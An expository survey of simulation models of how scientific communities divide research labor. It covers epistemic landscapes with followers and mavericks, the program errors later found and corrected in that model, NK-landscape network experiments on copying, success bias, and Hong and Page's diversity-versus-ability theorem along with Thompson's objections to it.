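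Weisberg and Muldoon had in mind fields where one success does not end the work, unlike the races for a single discovery that Kitcher and Strevens modeled. For example, after one group of chemists made new DNA bases that function like the natural ones, a second group built them into a strand of DNA, and a third used computers to study the stability of the resulting molecules. They think this kind of research is more common than races for a single discovery.

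An epistemic landscape is a map of one research topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialized conference. Each point is an approach, which combines a research question, instruments, a way of analyzing data and a background theory. Similar approaches are close together. The height of a point is the scientific significance of what that approach would reveal.

### The grid and the movement rules

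Weisberg and Muldoon's map is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Its opposite edges join, so a scientist who walks off one side comes back on the other. Most squares have a significance of 0. The rest, roughly a fifth, form two smooth hills. Significance jumps from 0 to 50 at the foot of each hill and then climbs to a single peak. One peak is slightly higher than the other.

The scientists start at random places on the plain and apply a movement rule once per cycle. Visiting a square uses no resources and immediately reveals its true significance. Visited squares stay marked, much as publications stay in the literature. The model has three kinds of scientists, who respond to these marks differently.

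Controls ignore everyone else. A control walks straight ahead, and if a step takes her to a less significant square, she goes back and picks a new direction at random. If the new square is equally significant, she has a 2 percent chance per cycle of setting off in a random direction.

A follower looks at the eight squares around her. If somebody has already visited any that are more significant than her own, she moves to the most significant of these. If the visited squares are no more significant than her own, she moves to an unvisited one, or stops if there is none. If nobody has visited any of the eight, she picks one at random.

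Mavericks avoid squares that anyone has visited. If a maverick's last move did not take him to a less significant square, he moves to a random unvisited neighboring square. If all eight neighbors have been visited, he moves to a more significant one, or stops if there is none. If his last move did take him to a less significant square, he goes back and tries again.

Consider a made-up corner of a landscape, which nobody can leave. Another scientist has already visited C2 and D2.

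| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 80 |

A follower who starts at B2 sees that C2 is worth 50 and moves there. From C2 she moves to D2, which is worth 60. None of the other seven squares around D2 has been visited, so she picks one at random. Three of them are worth more than D2 and three are worth less. Suppose she picks C3, worth 50. On her fourth move she returns to D2, the best visited square nearby. In four moves she has found one significant approach that nobody knew about.

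A maverick who starts at B2 avoids C2 because somebody has already been there. Of the seven other squares around him, only C3 is worth anything, so he will probably miss the hill on his first move. Suppose he goes to C1, worth 0, then to D1, worth 50, and then to E2, worth 70. His fourth move takes him to E1, which is worth only 60, so he will go back to E2 next. He reached the hill one move later than the follower, but he has found three new significant approaches.

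### Results for pure and mixed communities

Weisberg and Muldoon measured how long a community took to find both peaks. They also measured its "epistemic progress", the share of all significant squares that at least one member had visited.

Ten controls found both peaks within 50,000 cycles in 95 of 100 runs and took 6,075 cycles on average, or almost 17 years if a cycle is a day. Ten followers never found both peaks, and 200 followers found both in only 12 percent of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99 percent of runs and took 80 cycles on average.

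The mavericks also explored more of the hills. A community of 400 mavericks had visited 90 percent of the significant squares after 200 cycles. A community of 400 controls had visited 24 percent after 500 cycles and 69 percent after 10,000, while 400 followers stopped at 17 percent.

Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed mavericks with followers. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised progress after 500 cycles from 7 to 15 percent, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17 to 28 percent. They argued that if the mavericks had made all the extra progress themselves, the gain would have been about the same in both groups, or slightly smaller in the larger one. The larger group gained more, so they concluded that mavericks also help followers who are stuck.

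But the gain may simply have come from the mavericks' own work. In Weisberg and Muldoon's own results, ten mavericks working without any followers reached 12 percent after 500 cycles, which is more than they added to either group.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, a community of mavericks alone did better than any mixture of mavericks and followers. They nevertheless concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks, on the further assumption that mavericks are more expensive because they cannot borrow their colleagues' techniques and equipment. This assumption is plausible, but the model does not include research costs.

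### Errors in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original program and found that followers and controls did not move as the published rules describe.

In the program, a follower moved to a visited square if its significance was greater than or equal to that of her own square, while the published rule requires it to be greater. Every square on the plain has a significance of 0, so a follower with nobody near her took one step, saw that the square she had just left was visited and equally significant, and stepped back. She then moved back and forth between these two squares for the rest of the run. Followers could therefore succeed only if they started near a hill or near other scientists.

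The controls had a similar problem. On the plain they stood still 98 percent of the time, although the published rule can be read as requiring them to walk straight ahead. To see how much this mattered, Alexander and colleagues simulated ten scientists who wandered the plain at random and walked uphill once they reached a hill. These scientists found both peaks after 249 cycles on average, about 24 times faster than the original controls. Part of the gain came from their ability to see which way was uphill, but most of it must have come from moving in every cycle.

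Correcting the errors changed the results for ten scientists considerably.

| | Original: found both peaks | Original: average cycles | Corrected: found both peaks | Corrected: average cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Mavericks did worse in the corrected simulations than in the original ones. Neither error concerned them, so the two sets of simulations must also differ in some other way. In the corrected set, mavericks were no better than followers at finding peaks, and controls, who ignored one another, were better than both. With 100 scientists, all three kinds always found both peaks, which took controls 42 cycles on average and mavericks 54. After 200 cycles, the controls had visited 67 percent of the significant squares, the mavericks 37 percent and the followers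 23 percent.

Alexander and colleagues also counted followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the significant squares on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks accounted for the whole gain from adding them. Fifty mavericks explored 19 percent of the significant squares alongside 100 followers but 12 percent alongside 400.

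Alexander and colleagues simulated a "swarm", whose members keep some distance from their nearest colleagues, as birds in a flock do. Swarms of 100 found the peaks faster still, taking a median of 37 cycles to find both, compared with 54 for mavericks. But swarm scientists had an advantage that mavericks lacked, a 1.5 percent chance per cycle of guessing the direction of the peak when on a hill. The corrected controls, with a median of 41 cycles, are better evidence that avoiding other people's work need not be the best way to search.

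Alexander and colleagues replaced the two hills with landscapes on which an approach is a list of accepted or rejected propositions. When changing one proposition altered an approach's value unpredictably, copying other people's improvements did not affect how good an approach scientists found. Copying helped them find good approaches much faster when similar approaches had similar values. Weisberg and Muldoon's smooth hills are of this second type, so their landscape already favored learning from others. Nobody knows the shape of a real research topic's landscape, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that a model of this kind can ever establish that communities need a mixture of strategies.

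### A replication that kept the error

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the simulation in a different programming language, obtained results close to the original ones, and concluded that the original software had calculated correctly. But they kept the rule that lets a follower move to a square of equal value, and their followers got stuck as the original ones had. This kind of replication can rule out a software fault, but it cannot show whether the programmed rule is the one the modelers intended.

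They then tried two other rules. Followers who moved only to visited squares more significant than their current one became about ten times as efficient as the original followers. Followers who could also move to squares of equal value, but never back to one they had visited themselves, became about 15 times as efficient. The gain was smaller in the simulations by Alexander and colleagues, where 100 corrected followers explored 23 percent of the significant squares, compared with 7 percent under the original rule. We can therefore infer little about real followers from these multiples, but both teams found that one small change in a rule could greatly improve a community's performance.

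The followers' rule also affected how much mavericks helped the community. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that the type of follower mattered when mavericks made up 15 percent of the community or less, and mattered less and less as their share grew. When followers moved only to better squares, the number of mavericks hardly affected the total number of approaches the community tried.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also found that both kinds of improved follower did better than controls, and concluded that learning from colleagues is more efficient than working alone. Alexander and colleagues' simulations suggest the opposite. The results probably differ because Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto repaired only the followers. Their controls made about as much progress as the original ones, and so were probably still slow. Alexander and colleagues repaired both followers and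 controls, so their comparison is fairer.

### Explorers and extractors

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, accepted that adventurous and cautious scientists might help one another but argued that Weisberg and Muldoon's model could not show it. The model's followers spend much of their time repeating work, because they move to squares that others have visited, and only the first visit counts as progress. Real scientists can follow others and still contribute something new. After John Maynard Keynes broke with existing economic theory in 1936, for example, younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson developed formal models and policy advice from his ideas.

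Thoma points out that 400 of the original followers tried only slightly more than 1,000 approaches in 500 cycles, or about three each. The programming error accounts for most of this, since 400 people who each move back and forth between two squares visit at most 800. But even correctly programmed followers would have little purpose in the model, because a community has no reason to include them if mavericks make more discoveries without using more resources.

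The second objection is that scientists in the original model cannot see far enough. They see only the eight squares around them and move one square at a time. If 200 cycles represent about 33 years of research, each cycle lasts two months, so scientists know nothing of work two squares away, which they could have reached themselves in four months. Hicks could then have read an early paper by Keynes without learning that the *General Theory* existed.

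Thoma therefore changed both the scientists' rules and their range. Explorers go to the unvisited square farthest from any their colleagues have visited. In areas nobody has visited, they go straight ahead and turn back if they start going downhill. Extractors go to the unvisited square closest to the best one that somebody else has found. Neither kind repeats work unless every square within reach has been visited. Thoma measured success as the share of the landscape's total significance that the community had discovered.

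When scientists could see and move only one square, division of labor did not help. After 50 cycles, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the total significance, while 20 explorers and 20 extractors had found 8 percent. The mixed group moved slightly ahead after 300 cycles, but by then only a tenth of the significance remained to be found.

At ranges of three squares or more, mixed groups did best, followed by extractors alone and then explorers alone. The advantage of mixing grew with range up to ten squares, the longest limited range that Thoma simulated. Mixed groups were also more predictable. After 150 cycles at a range of ten, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone but 3.1 when 40 percent of the group were explorers. If no explorer finds a hill, the extractors may have nothing good to follow.

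According to Thoma, however, dividing the labor between explorers and extractors helps only if scientists are not too inflexible in choosing new topics and not too ignorant of work unlike their own. An explorer's discovery of a hill does not help extractors who never hear of it or cannot reach it. The simulations always varied scientists' range of vision and range of movement together, so they do not show which matters more.

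When range was unlimited, so that everybody could see and reach the whole landscape, mixed groups still did best, but the community progressed more slowly than at a range of ten. Extractors seemed to neglect the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one. This resembles Kitcher's problem, in which everyone prefers the more promising method. In this model, limited knowledge of other people's work partly prevents the problem.

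The model does not explain why anyone would choose to explore. At a range of ten, an extractor found more than four times as much significance as an explorer. Thoma suggests that explorers are rewarded in other ways, since funders favor novel proposals and fame often goes to people who start something new. Strevens's priority rule could have a similar effect. But the scientists in the simulation cannot change strategy, so the simulation does not show whether such rewards would attract the right number of explorers.

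Thoma's main result held when the landscape had three or four hills with the same total significance. But all these landscapes were smooth, and extractors do well because good approaches lie next to other good ones. They would find far fewer good approaches nearby in a field where a small change could ruin a good one.

### Hard and easy landscapes

Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, asked on which kinds of landscape a mixture of strategies helps. Pöyhönen first added a delay to the original model, so that a scientist who entered an unvisited square had to wait ten cycles. An even mix of mavericks and followers then achieved a higher average significance across the community than mavericks alone. So Weisberg and Muldoon's guess about costs can be right, although a mix of followers and corrected controls did slightly better still.

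Pöyhönen then built a new model, partly because the "epistemic progress" measure gives equal weight to the foot of a hill and its peak. In the new model, scientists gain more from more significant squares. Each cycle of work uses up a fixed share of what a square has left, so a community that crowds onto one peak wastes effort. At a rate of 1 percent, one scientist needs about 500 cycles to extract nearly everything from a square.

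All 50 scientists can see how well everyone else is doing. When a scientist's last step took her downhill, she considers a more successful colleague and moves toward that colleague if the gain in significance divided by the distance exceeds her personal threshold. Suppose a colleague 30 squares away has an approach 900 points more significant than hers, a gain of 30 per square. A scientist with a threshold of 1 moves toward the colleague, while one with a threshold of 100 keeps searching on her own.

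On two smooth hills the differences were negligible. After 400 cycles at the 1 percent rate, independent scientists with thresholds around 100 had extracted 40.5 percent of the total value, compared with 40.1 percent for sociable ones with thresholds around 1 and 41.1 percent for a group with thresholds spread between 1 and 100. Independent scientists worked on both hills at once, while sociable ones all went to one hill, exhausted it and then had to look for the other.

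Pöyhönen next added small bumps across the landscape to represent dead ends, approaches that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist elsewhere. Independent scientists got stuck on the bumps. Sociable ones did much better because a colleague's success gave them a reason to leave a bump and cross less promising ground. But they still tended to gather on one hill, and after exhausting it they often never found the second.

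Replacing 10 of the 50 sociable scientists with independent ones improved the results. At least one of the independent scientists was usually working on the neglected hill, so when the first hill had been fully explored, the others could see where to go next. Results were best when 10 to 20 percent of the scientists were independent. Above that share, too many scientists were stuck on bumps.

The mixture therefore helped on moderately hard landscapes and made almost no difference on easy ones. On very rugged landscapes, no strategy made much progress. The results also depended on how quickly approaches ran out. Independent scientists could do better than sociable ones when a single visit used up a tenth or more of a square's value. Pöyhönen did not fit these settings to any real field, so the 10 to 20 percent figure describes only the simulation and should not be read as hiring advice.

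### Searching for options instead of choosing between them

Chemists in Kitcher's model know their options from the start, whereas scientists on a landscape have to discover them, and one scientist's discovery shows others where to look next. Scientists on a landscape can also have different strategies for choosing an approach, which those in Kitcher's and Strevens's models cannot. Alexander and colleagues distinguish this from working on different approaches. A community can spread out even though all its members use the same strategy, as the corrected controls did, so a variety of approaches does not prove that a community has, or needs, a variety of strategies.

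The landscape model omits the unlucky experiments that made Zollman's problem difficult. Scientists learn an approach's exact value by visiting it once, so they never abandon a good one because of a misleading result.

Alexander and colleagues suggest that the maverick's strategy could become a liability if scientists make mistakes. If the first visitor to a peak reports finding nothing, mavericks will stay away from it. If each visitor has a 20 percent chance of missing a peak, mavericks who trust the first report would overlook one peak in five, perhaps for a long time. Controls do not read reports, and the chance that three of them would all miss the same peak is under 1 percent. A community would discover the mistake through duplicated work, which counts for nothing on Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape.

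The model also requires all scientists to judge significance in nearly the same way. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, give a counterexample from the study of photosynthesis. The chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model of the process in 1843 because he wanted to improve crops, while Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers with different aims adapted parts of both.

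Michelini and Osorio simulated scientists who agree about the value of some components of an approach and disagree about others. Each scientist measures success by her own standards, and the community's success is the average of its members' success. These communities benefited greatly when members shared every approach they had tried, including those they thought worthless, because an approach that is useless to one scientist may be what another needs. For the same reason, a maverick who avoids every approach that a colleague has tried and rejected could miss the one that would suit him best. Under certain conditions, scientists who disagreed moderately about value were more satisfied with their results than scientists who shared uniform standards.

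## Copying others on problems with many peaks

On one of Weisberg and Muldoon's smooth hills, a scientist can reach the top by repeatedly stepping uphill. Many research problems are harder because an approach combines several choices that affect one another, and a change that helps in one combination does harm in another. Researchers in management, psychology and cultural evolution have studied how groups search for solutions to such problems when their members can copy one another, including in laboratory experiments with people.

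### The NK landscape

A standard way to build such a problem is the NK landscape, which comes from theoretical biology. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes an amount that depends on that choice and on K of the others, and the solution's value is the average of the N contributions. Modelers usually draw the contributions at random from between 0 and 1.

Suppose a chemist has to decide whether to heat a mixture, whether to stir it and whether to add a catalyst, so N is 3. Let K be 1, so that each choice's contribution also depends on one other choice. Heating depends on stirring, stirring on the catalyst, and the catalyst on heating. For simplicity, all three choices follow the same rule. A choice contributes 0.9 if it and the choice it depends on are both yes, and 0.6 if both are no. It contributes 0.2 if it is yes and the other is no, and 0.3 if it is no and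 the other is yes.

| Solution | Contributions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Any one | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Any two | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

A peak is a solution that no single change can improve. This landscape has two peaks, doing none of the three (0.60) and doing all three (0.90). A chemist who starts with none and tries one change at a time will stay there, because every change makes the result worse. She could reach the higher peak only by accepting results of 0.37 and then 0.47 on the way.

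Landscapes have more peaks when K is larger. If K is 0, a scientist can settle each choice separately, and there is only one peak. At the other extreme, each choice's contribution depends on all the other choices, so changing one choice alters every contribution. With 15 choices there are 32,768 solutions, and each has 15 neighbors that differ from it by one choice. A solution is a peak if it is better than all 15 neighbors. The chance of that is 1 in 16, so the landscape has 2,048 peaks on average.

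### Why well-connected groups lead early

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching landscapes of this kind. Each agent copies the best solution among the agents it is linked to if that solution is better than its own. Otherwise it changes one of its choices at random and keeps the change if it helps. Lazer and Friedman compared networks that spread information quickly, which this literature calls efficient, with networks that spread it slowly.

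Three chemists are working on the small landscape. Ann uses none of the three steps (0.60), Ben uses two (0.47) and Carla uses one (0.37). If they all see one another's work, Ben and Carla copy Ann in the first round. All three are then on the lower peak, and none of them will ever leave it.

Now suppose Carla sees Ann and Ben, but they see only her. In the first round Carla copies Ann. Ben has nobody better to copy, so he tries one of three possible changes, one of which leads to the higher peak. If he finds it, Carla copies him in the second round and Ann copies Carla in the third. If he does not, he copies Ann's solution from Carla in the second round. The slower network therefore has a one in three chance of a much better result, and otherwise reaches the same result as the faster network a round later.

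In a complete network of 100 agents, everybody adopts the best starting solution after one round. All 100 then try to improve it and quickly reach a nearby peak. In a ring, that solution would need 50 rounds to reach everyone. Meanwhile, agents elsewhere improve other solutions, so the group ends up comparing several peaks. Lazer and Friedman found that on complex problems, networks that spread information efficiently did better in the short run and worse in the long run. Over intermediate periods, moderately connected networks did best.

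This resembles the Zollman effect, but it doesn't depend on bad luck, since Lazer and Friedman's agents know exactly how good each solution is. They settle too early because they copy a good solution before trying to improve their own.

### Experiments with people

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), the psychologists Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone tested groups of people on a simpler search problem. Participants guessed numbers and received a score for each guess, which their neighbors in the network also saw. In one experiment, members of a group tended to converge on similar guesses even when a different guess was equally good. In two others, networks made up of local clusters did better when the problem rewarded broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better when less exploration was needed. This agrees with the simulations,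 where slow networks help only if there are better solutions to find beyond the first good one.

In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and the sociologist Duncan Watts reported the opposite result from 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. The groups played Wildcat Wells, a game in which players look for oil on a hidden map. In each of the eight networks Mason and Watts used, every player saw the results of three others, so the networks had equally many links and differed only in how quickly information could cross them.

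Groups that shared information did better on average than people who searched alone, because good solutions spread. Efficient networks also did better than inefficient ones, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a landscape that should have favored the inefficient ones. People in efficient networks explored more than people in inefficient ones. Mason and Watts attribute the result to players' decisions about when to explore, which depended on the network, on strategic considerations and on how much better one peak was than another. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) has since tested groups of language models on the same eight networks.

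*Collective minds* describes a 2016 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover three levels of chemical compounds in a virtual laboratory. Participants had to build on earlier discoveries. Some groups worked all together, while others were only partly connected, working as three pairs that exchanged members twice. The partly connected groups got further up the levels.

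*Greater than the sum of its parts?* reports that separate groups that later pooled their knowledge made successful combinations that did not appear in fully connected groups. Suppose an advanced compound requires two simpler ones, and people can discover either by following one of two equally attractive paths. A group of six that copies its first success will know only one of the compounds. If three pairs each pick a path at random, there is a 75 percent chance that both paths will be followed. But the pairs must then exchange members, or nobody will know both compounds. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports modeling in which an intermediate amount of connection can be best for this reason.

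In a later experiment, *Network Structure Improves Collective Learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) used problems closer to professional research. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better solutions to complex statistical modeling problems. Groups with inefficient networks did better than groups with efficient ones in every trial, on both their best and their average solutions. Martin Jönsson, Ulrike Hahn and Erik Olsson also found in 2015 that a less connected group beat a fully connected one, though their participants estimated quantities rather than searching for solutions.

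The 2012 and 2020 experiments point in opposite directions even though both used people, so the disagreement is not due to a difference between people and simulated agents.

### Copying the best or the majority

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offered an explanation. They simulated 100 agents on an NK landscape with 15 choices, each depending on seven others, and ran every combination of network and strategy 1,000 times, for 200 rounds each time. Each round, an agent looks at the solutions of three randomly chosen contacts and considers either the best or the most common of them, depending on its strategy. If that solution is better than its own, the agent adopts it. Otherwise, the agent tries changing one of its own choices.

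Inefficient networks performed better when agents copied the best performer, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but efficient networks performed better when agents copied the majority, as in the Mason and Watts experiment. Across the networks, the correlation between average performance and the longest distance between two agents was 0.83 when agents copied the best performer and −0.77 when they copied the majority.

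The two rules differ most at the start, when every agent has a random solution. About three-quarters of agents that copy the best of three contacts give up their own solutions at once, because an agent's own solution is the best of the four only a quarter of the time. An agent that follows the majority looks for a solution that at least two of its three contacts share. With 32,768 possible solutions, it almost never finds one, so it works on its own.

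A slow network helps agents who copy the best performer, because they would otherwise agree before exploring much. Agents who copy the majority already explore a lot, so they benefit from a network that spreads their findings quickly. Barkoczi and Galesic conclude that a group does well when either its network or its copying rule encourages exploration and the other encourages quick agreement.

Majority copying was also the better rule on the complex landscape in every network when agents looked at only three others. Agents who looked at nine did worse. This is partly because a small sample sometimes makes a rare solution look common, and a rare but better solution can spread by majority copying only when it looks common. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's contacts have one solution and 20 percent have a better one. The better solution has a majority in the sample about 10 percent of the time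 if the agent looks at three contacts, and about 2 percent of the time if it looks at nine. On a landscape with a single peak, copying the best was the fastest rule, since there was no wrong peak to settle on.

Barkoczi and Galesic say they do not know which rules people followed in the 2012 experiment. Their evidence for majority copying is that players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution if two or all three of their neighbors had it. But players who always copied their best neighbor could also produce this pattern, because good solutions get copied, so several neighbors will often share the best one.

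The 2020 competitions fit Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation better. The interface let participants copy a neighbor only when that neighbor had a better solution, and it pointed out the better solution, which encourages people to follow the best performer. On their account, inefficient networks should perform better in that case, and these networks did. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a copying rule as well as to a network.

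*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates groups whose members sometimes copy better solutions and sometimes work together, which lets one member find an improvement that another could not see. When copying dominates, inefficient networks do better, and groups often do worse than if their members had worked alone. When collaboration dominates, highly connected networks do better. In Mason and Watts's experiments, though, groups that shared information outperformed people working alone, so copying harmed the real players less than it harmed the simulated agents.

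### Puzzles and research

A player in Wildcat Wells learns at once how much each well produced and can copy a neighbor's solution in the next round. A scientist may wait years to learn whether an approach was worth taking, gets no score for it, and may need months to switch to a colleague's method. Because copying takes so much time and effort, a field has some of the protection that a slow network gives a laboratory group, even if everybody reads every paper. But a bad project can also take up several years of a doctoral student's time, rather than one round of a game, which makes a method that has already worked more attractive.

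The incentives also differ, because a player who copies a neighbor's solution gets the neighbor's score, whereas the priority rule gives a scientist a reason to look elsewhere. The data science competitions are the closest of these experiments to real research, since the participants built statistical models, but they too received an exact score for each attempt. These competitions may resemble fields that measure progress with a shared test. In general, the experiments are better evidence of how people copy than of which network would suit a science.

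Probably the most important difference is that scientists can't see a theory's exact score. If they can only estimate how good each theory is, copying the one that looks best tends to favor theories whose estimates are too high. Suppose all theories are equally good, and the errors in their estimated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three theories will appear 0.85 better than it is, and the best-looking of 100 will appear 2.5 better. A scientist who hears from more people is therefore more likely to copy a theory that looks better than it is.

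### When success is hard to judge

*Nothing Deceives Like Success*, by Avery Louis and Marina Dubova, simulates a community with this problem. The simulated world has three to eight variables. In some regions a theory can capture how the variables are related, and everywhere else there is only noise. Between 20 and 200 scientists share 2,500 experiments over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that learns from examples to predict values. A scientist whose theory seems to be doing badly is more likely to replace parts of it with parts of a colleague's theory.

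Louis and Dubova varied success bias, which is how strongly scientists prefer colleagues whose theories look successful. They measured each theory's quality in two ways. Perceived success is how well the theory fits the data that scientists have collected, which is all they can see. Actual success is how well it predicts new points from the simulated world. They ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings.

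Scientists overrated their theories in every kind of community, including those in which nobody learned from anyone else. As the number of variables grew and problems became harder, perceived success stayed about the same while actual success fell. The correlation between this gap and the number of variables was 0.82.

Strong success bias widened the gap further by slightly raising the average perceived quality of theories while hardly changing their average actual quality (a correlation of −0.05). It had larger effects on the worst and best theories, improving the worst quarter (0.36) and making the best quarter worse (−0.57). The last correlation means that differences in success bias account for about a third of the variation in the quality of the best theories.

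One reason is that scientists ended up with similar theories. Within a community, the typical distance between the predictions of two theories was 5.5 under strong success bias and 20.7 under weak success bias. Scientists with bad theories gained from dropping them, but fewer different theories remained that somebody might have developed into a better one.

The second reason is that influence did not reliably track quality. Louis and Dubova measured how often others adopted a scientist's theory, directly or through intermediaries, and compared this with its actual success. The match weakened as theories grew larger, and at the largest size it was no better than chance. A larger neural network can memorize noise in its data, so it looks accurate but predicts new results badly.

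When influence did track quality, success bias helped communities, but mostly by improving their weakest theories. Even where success-biased scientists judged quality well, the median error of their best theories was 88, higher than the 68 without success bias. Better judgment therefore helps a community drop bad theories but does not make up for the variety it loses by copying.

Louis and Dubova then used a search program to find the settings that made theories look as successful as possible. The search arrived at strong success bias and the largest theories. Compared with communities under randomly chosen settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and at the 32nd for actual success. Because the program increased both copying and theory size, this result does not show how much harm each caused. The tiny correlation between success bias and average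 quality suggests that oversized theories caused much of the harm.

In these communities, a few scientists had most of the influence. On a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (complete inequality), inequality in influence was 0.69, while inequality in citations across five real fields ranged from 0.63 in genetics to 0.80 in astrophysics. Louis and Dubova suggest that scientists who pursue apparent success may contribute to this inequality. The match is weak evidence, since the range across real fields is wide and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

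In each of Louis and Dubova's simulations, every scientist had the same success bias and held only one theory at a time. Communities in Pöyhönen's landscape simulations did best when a minority of scientists worked independently, and a few scientists who ignored apparent success might also protect a community in Louis and Dubova's model. Louis and Dubova leave mixed communities for future work and warn that their results may have little application where nobody knows the structure of the problem or the scientists' abilities.

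The value of success bias also depends on what a community needs from its theories. Copying whatever seems to work is a sensible policy for engineers who want to be sure that none of their bridges falls down, because raising the quality of their worst designs matters most. Medical researchers who need one effective vaccine depend on the quality of their best candidate, and copying could lead them to miss it.

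## Varied problem solvers against the best problem solvers

In most simulations of copying, all the agents search in the same way and differ only in the solutions they have found. People also differ in how they search, and a team may benefit from that. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organization that tests 1,000 applicants and wants to hire 20 of them to solve a hard problem. They describe conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random do better than the 20 highest scorers.

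### Searching a ring

In their simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent's search rule consists of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which tell it how many steps ahead to look. The agent goes through the numbers in order, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when all three numbers fail in a row. The order of the numbers matters, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 rules. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. The agents differ in where they look but, unlike Weisberg and Muldoon's followers and mavericks, all treat their colleagues' work the same way.

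Hong and Page illustrate a search with a ring of 200 points and an agent with the rule (1, 4, 11) that starts at point 194. The values here are made up.

| Point | 194 | 195 | 198 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 25 | 62 | 88 | 51 | 30 | 70 | 93 | 33 |

The agent looks one step ahead, finds that point 195 is worse, and stays. It then looks four steps ahead and moves to point 198. Next it looks eleven steps ahead, which is point 9 because the numbering starts again after 200, and moves there. From point 9 it looks at points 10, 13 and 20. All three are worse, so it stops with a value of 88.

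The agents in a team work in relay, each starting where the one before it stopped, until none of them can improve on the solution. If the next agent has the rule (4, 11, 1), it looks at the same three points in a different order and finds no improvement. An agent with the rule (2, 7, 9) looks at point 11, which is worse than the current point, and then at point 16, which is worth 93. The first agent can then continue from there.

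A team gets stuck only where every member gets stuck, and the best agents on a ring tend to get stuck in the same places. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation and listed the nine best rules on several rings. On one ring, all nine rules used only the numbers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12. A team with only these five numbers can check five points ahead, so it gets stuck at about one point in six, because its current point and the five ahead are equally likely to be the highest. Nine random agents usually have about 11 of the 12 numbers between them, so they get stuck at only about one point in twelve.

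Hong and Page averaged the teams' scores over 50 trials.

| Team | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, numbers up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, numbers up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, numbers up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team's lead over the team of top performers shrinks with 20 agents because a larger group of top performers is more varied. The lead grows when the numbers in agents' heuristics go up to 20, since random agents then have more ways to differ. Grim and colleagues got a similar result with teams of nine, with the random team winning on 97.6 percent of 1,000 rings.

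The agents on the random team were individually almost as good as the best ones, however. In a typical run, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. Teamwork added about six points to the average score of the ten best agents and about nine to that of the ten random ones. In Hong and Page's hiring example, applicants' test scores range much more widely, from 60 to 90 percent. If the agents had differed that much, choosing them at random would have lowered the team's average ability more.

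### The theorem and Thompson's objections

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It concerns a finite pool of types of agent, from which one can draw as often as one likes, so the same type can come up many times. They assume that:

- an agent never ends at a worse solution than it started from, and stays where it stops;
- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point;
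- for every other solution, at least one type of agent would move away from it;
- one type has a higher average score than all the others.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, there is a team size and a larger number of candidates for which a random team beats a team of the same size made up of the best candidates. A large enough random team includes every type, so it stops only at the best solution. If there are enough candidates, the best are all copies of the single best type, and a team of copies gets stuck wherever a single copy would.

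Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two solutions, A and B, tie for second place. One agent moves from A to B, and another moves from B back to A. Both moves satisfy the third assumption, but neither is an improvement, so the team never reaches the best solution. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value.

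Thompson considers the corrected theorem trivial and illustrates it with a die whose faces stand for six types of agent, with type 1 the best. Fifty throws have a less than 0.1 percent chance of missing at least one of the six types. In 10,000 throws, type 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so the best fifty agents will all be copies of type 1. The fifty random agents win because they include the best type and five others, while the fifty best are in effect one agent. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant, and real people who are equally good at a job would divide the work, whereas ten copies of a house-painting program would all paint the same wall.

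The theorem also does not cover the simulation. Thompson points out that if agents cannot reach the highest point on the ring from the second highest, they all get stuck at the second highest, which violates the third assumption. With numbers up to 20, the chance that they can reach it is only about 1 percent.

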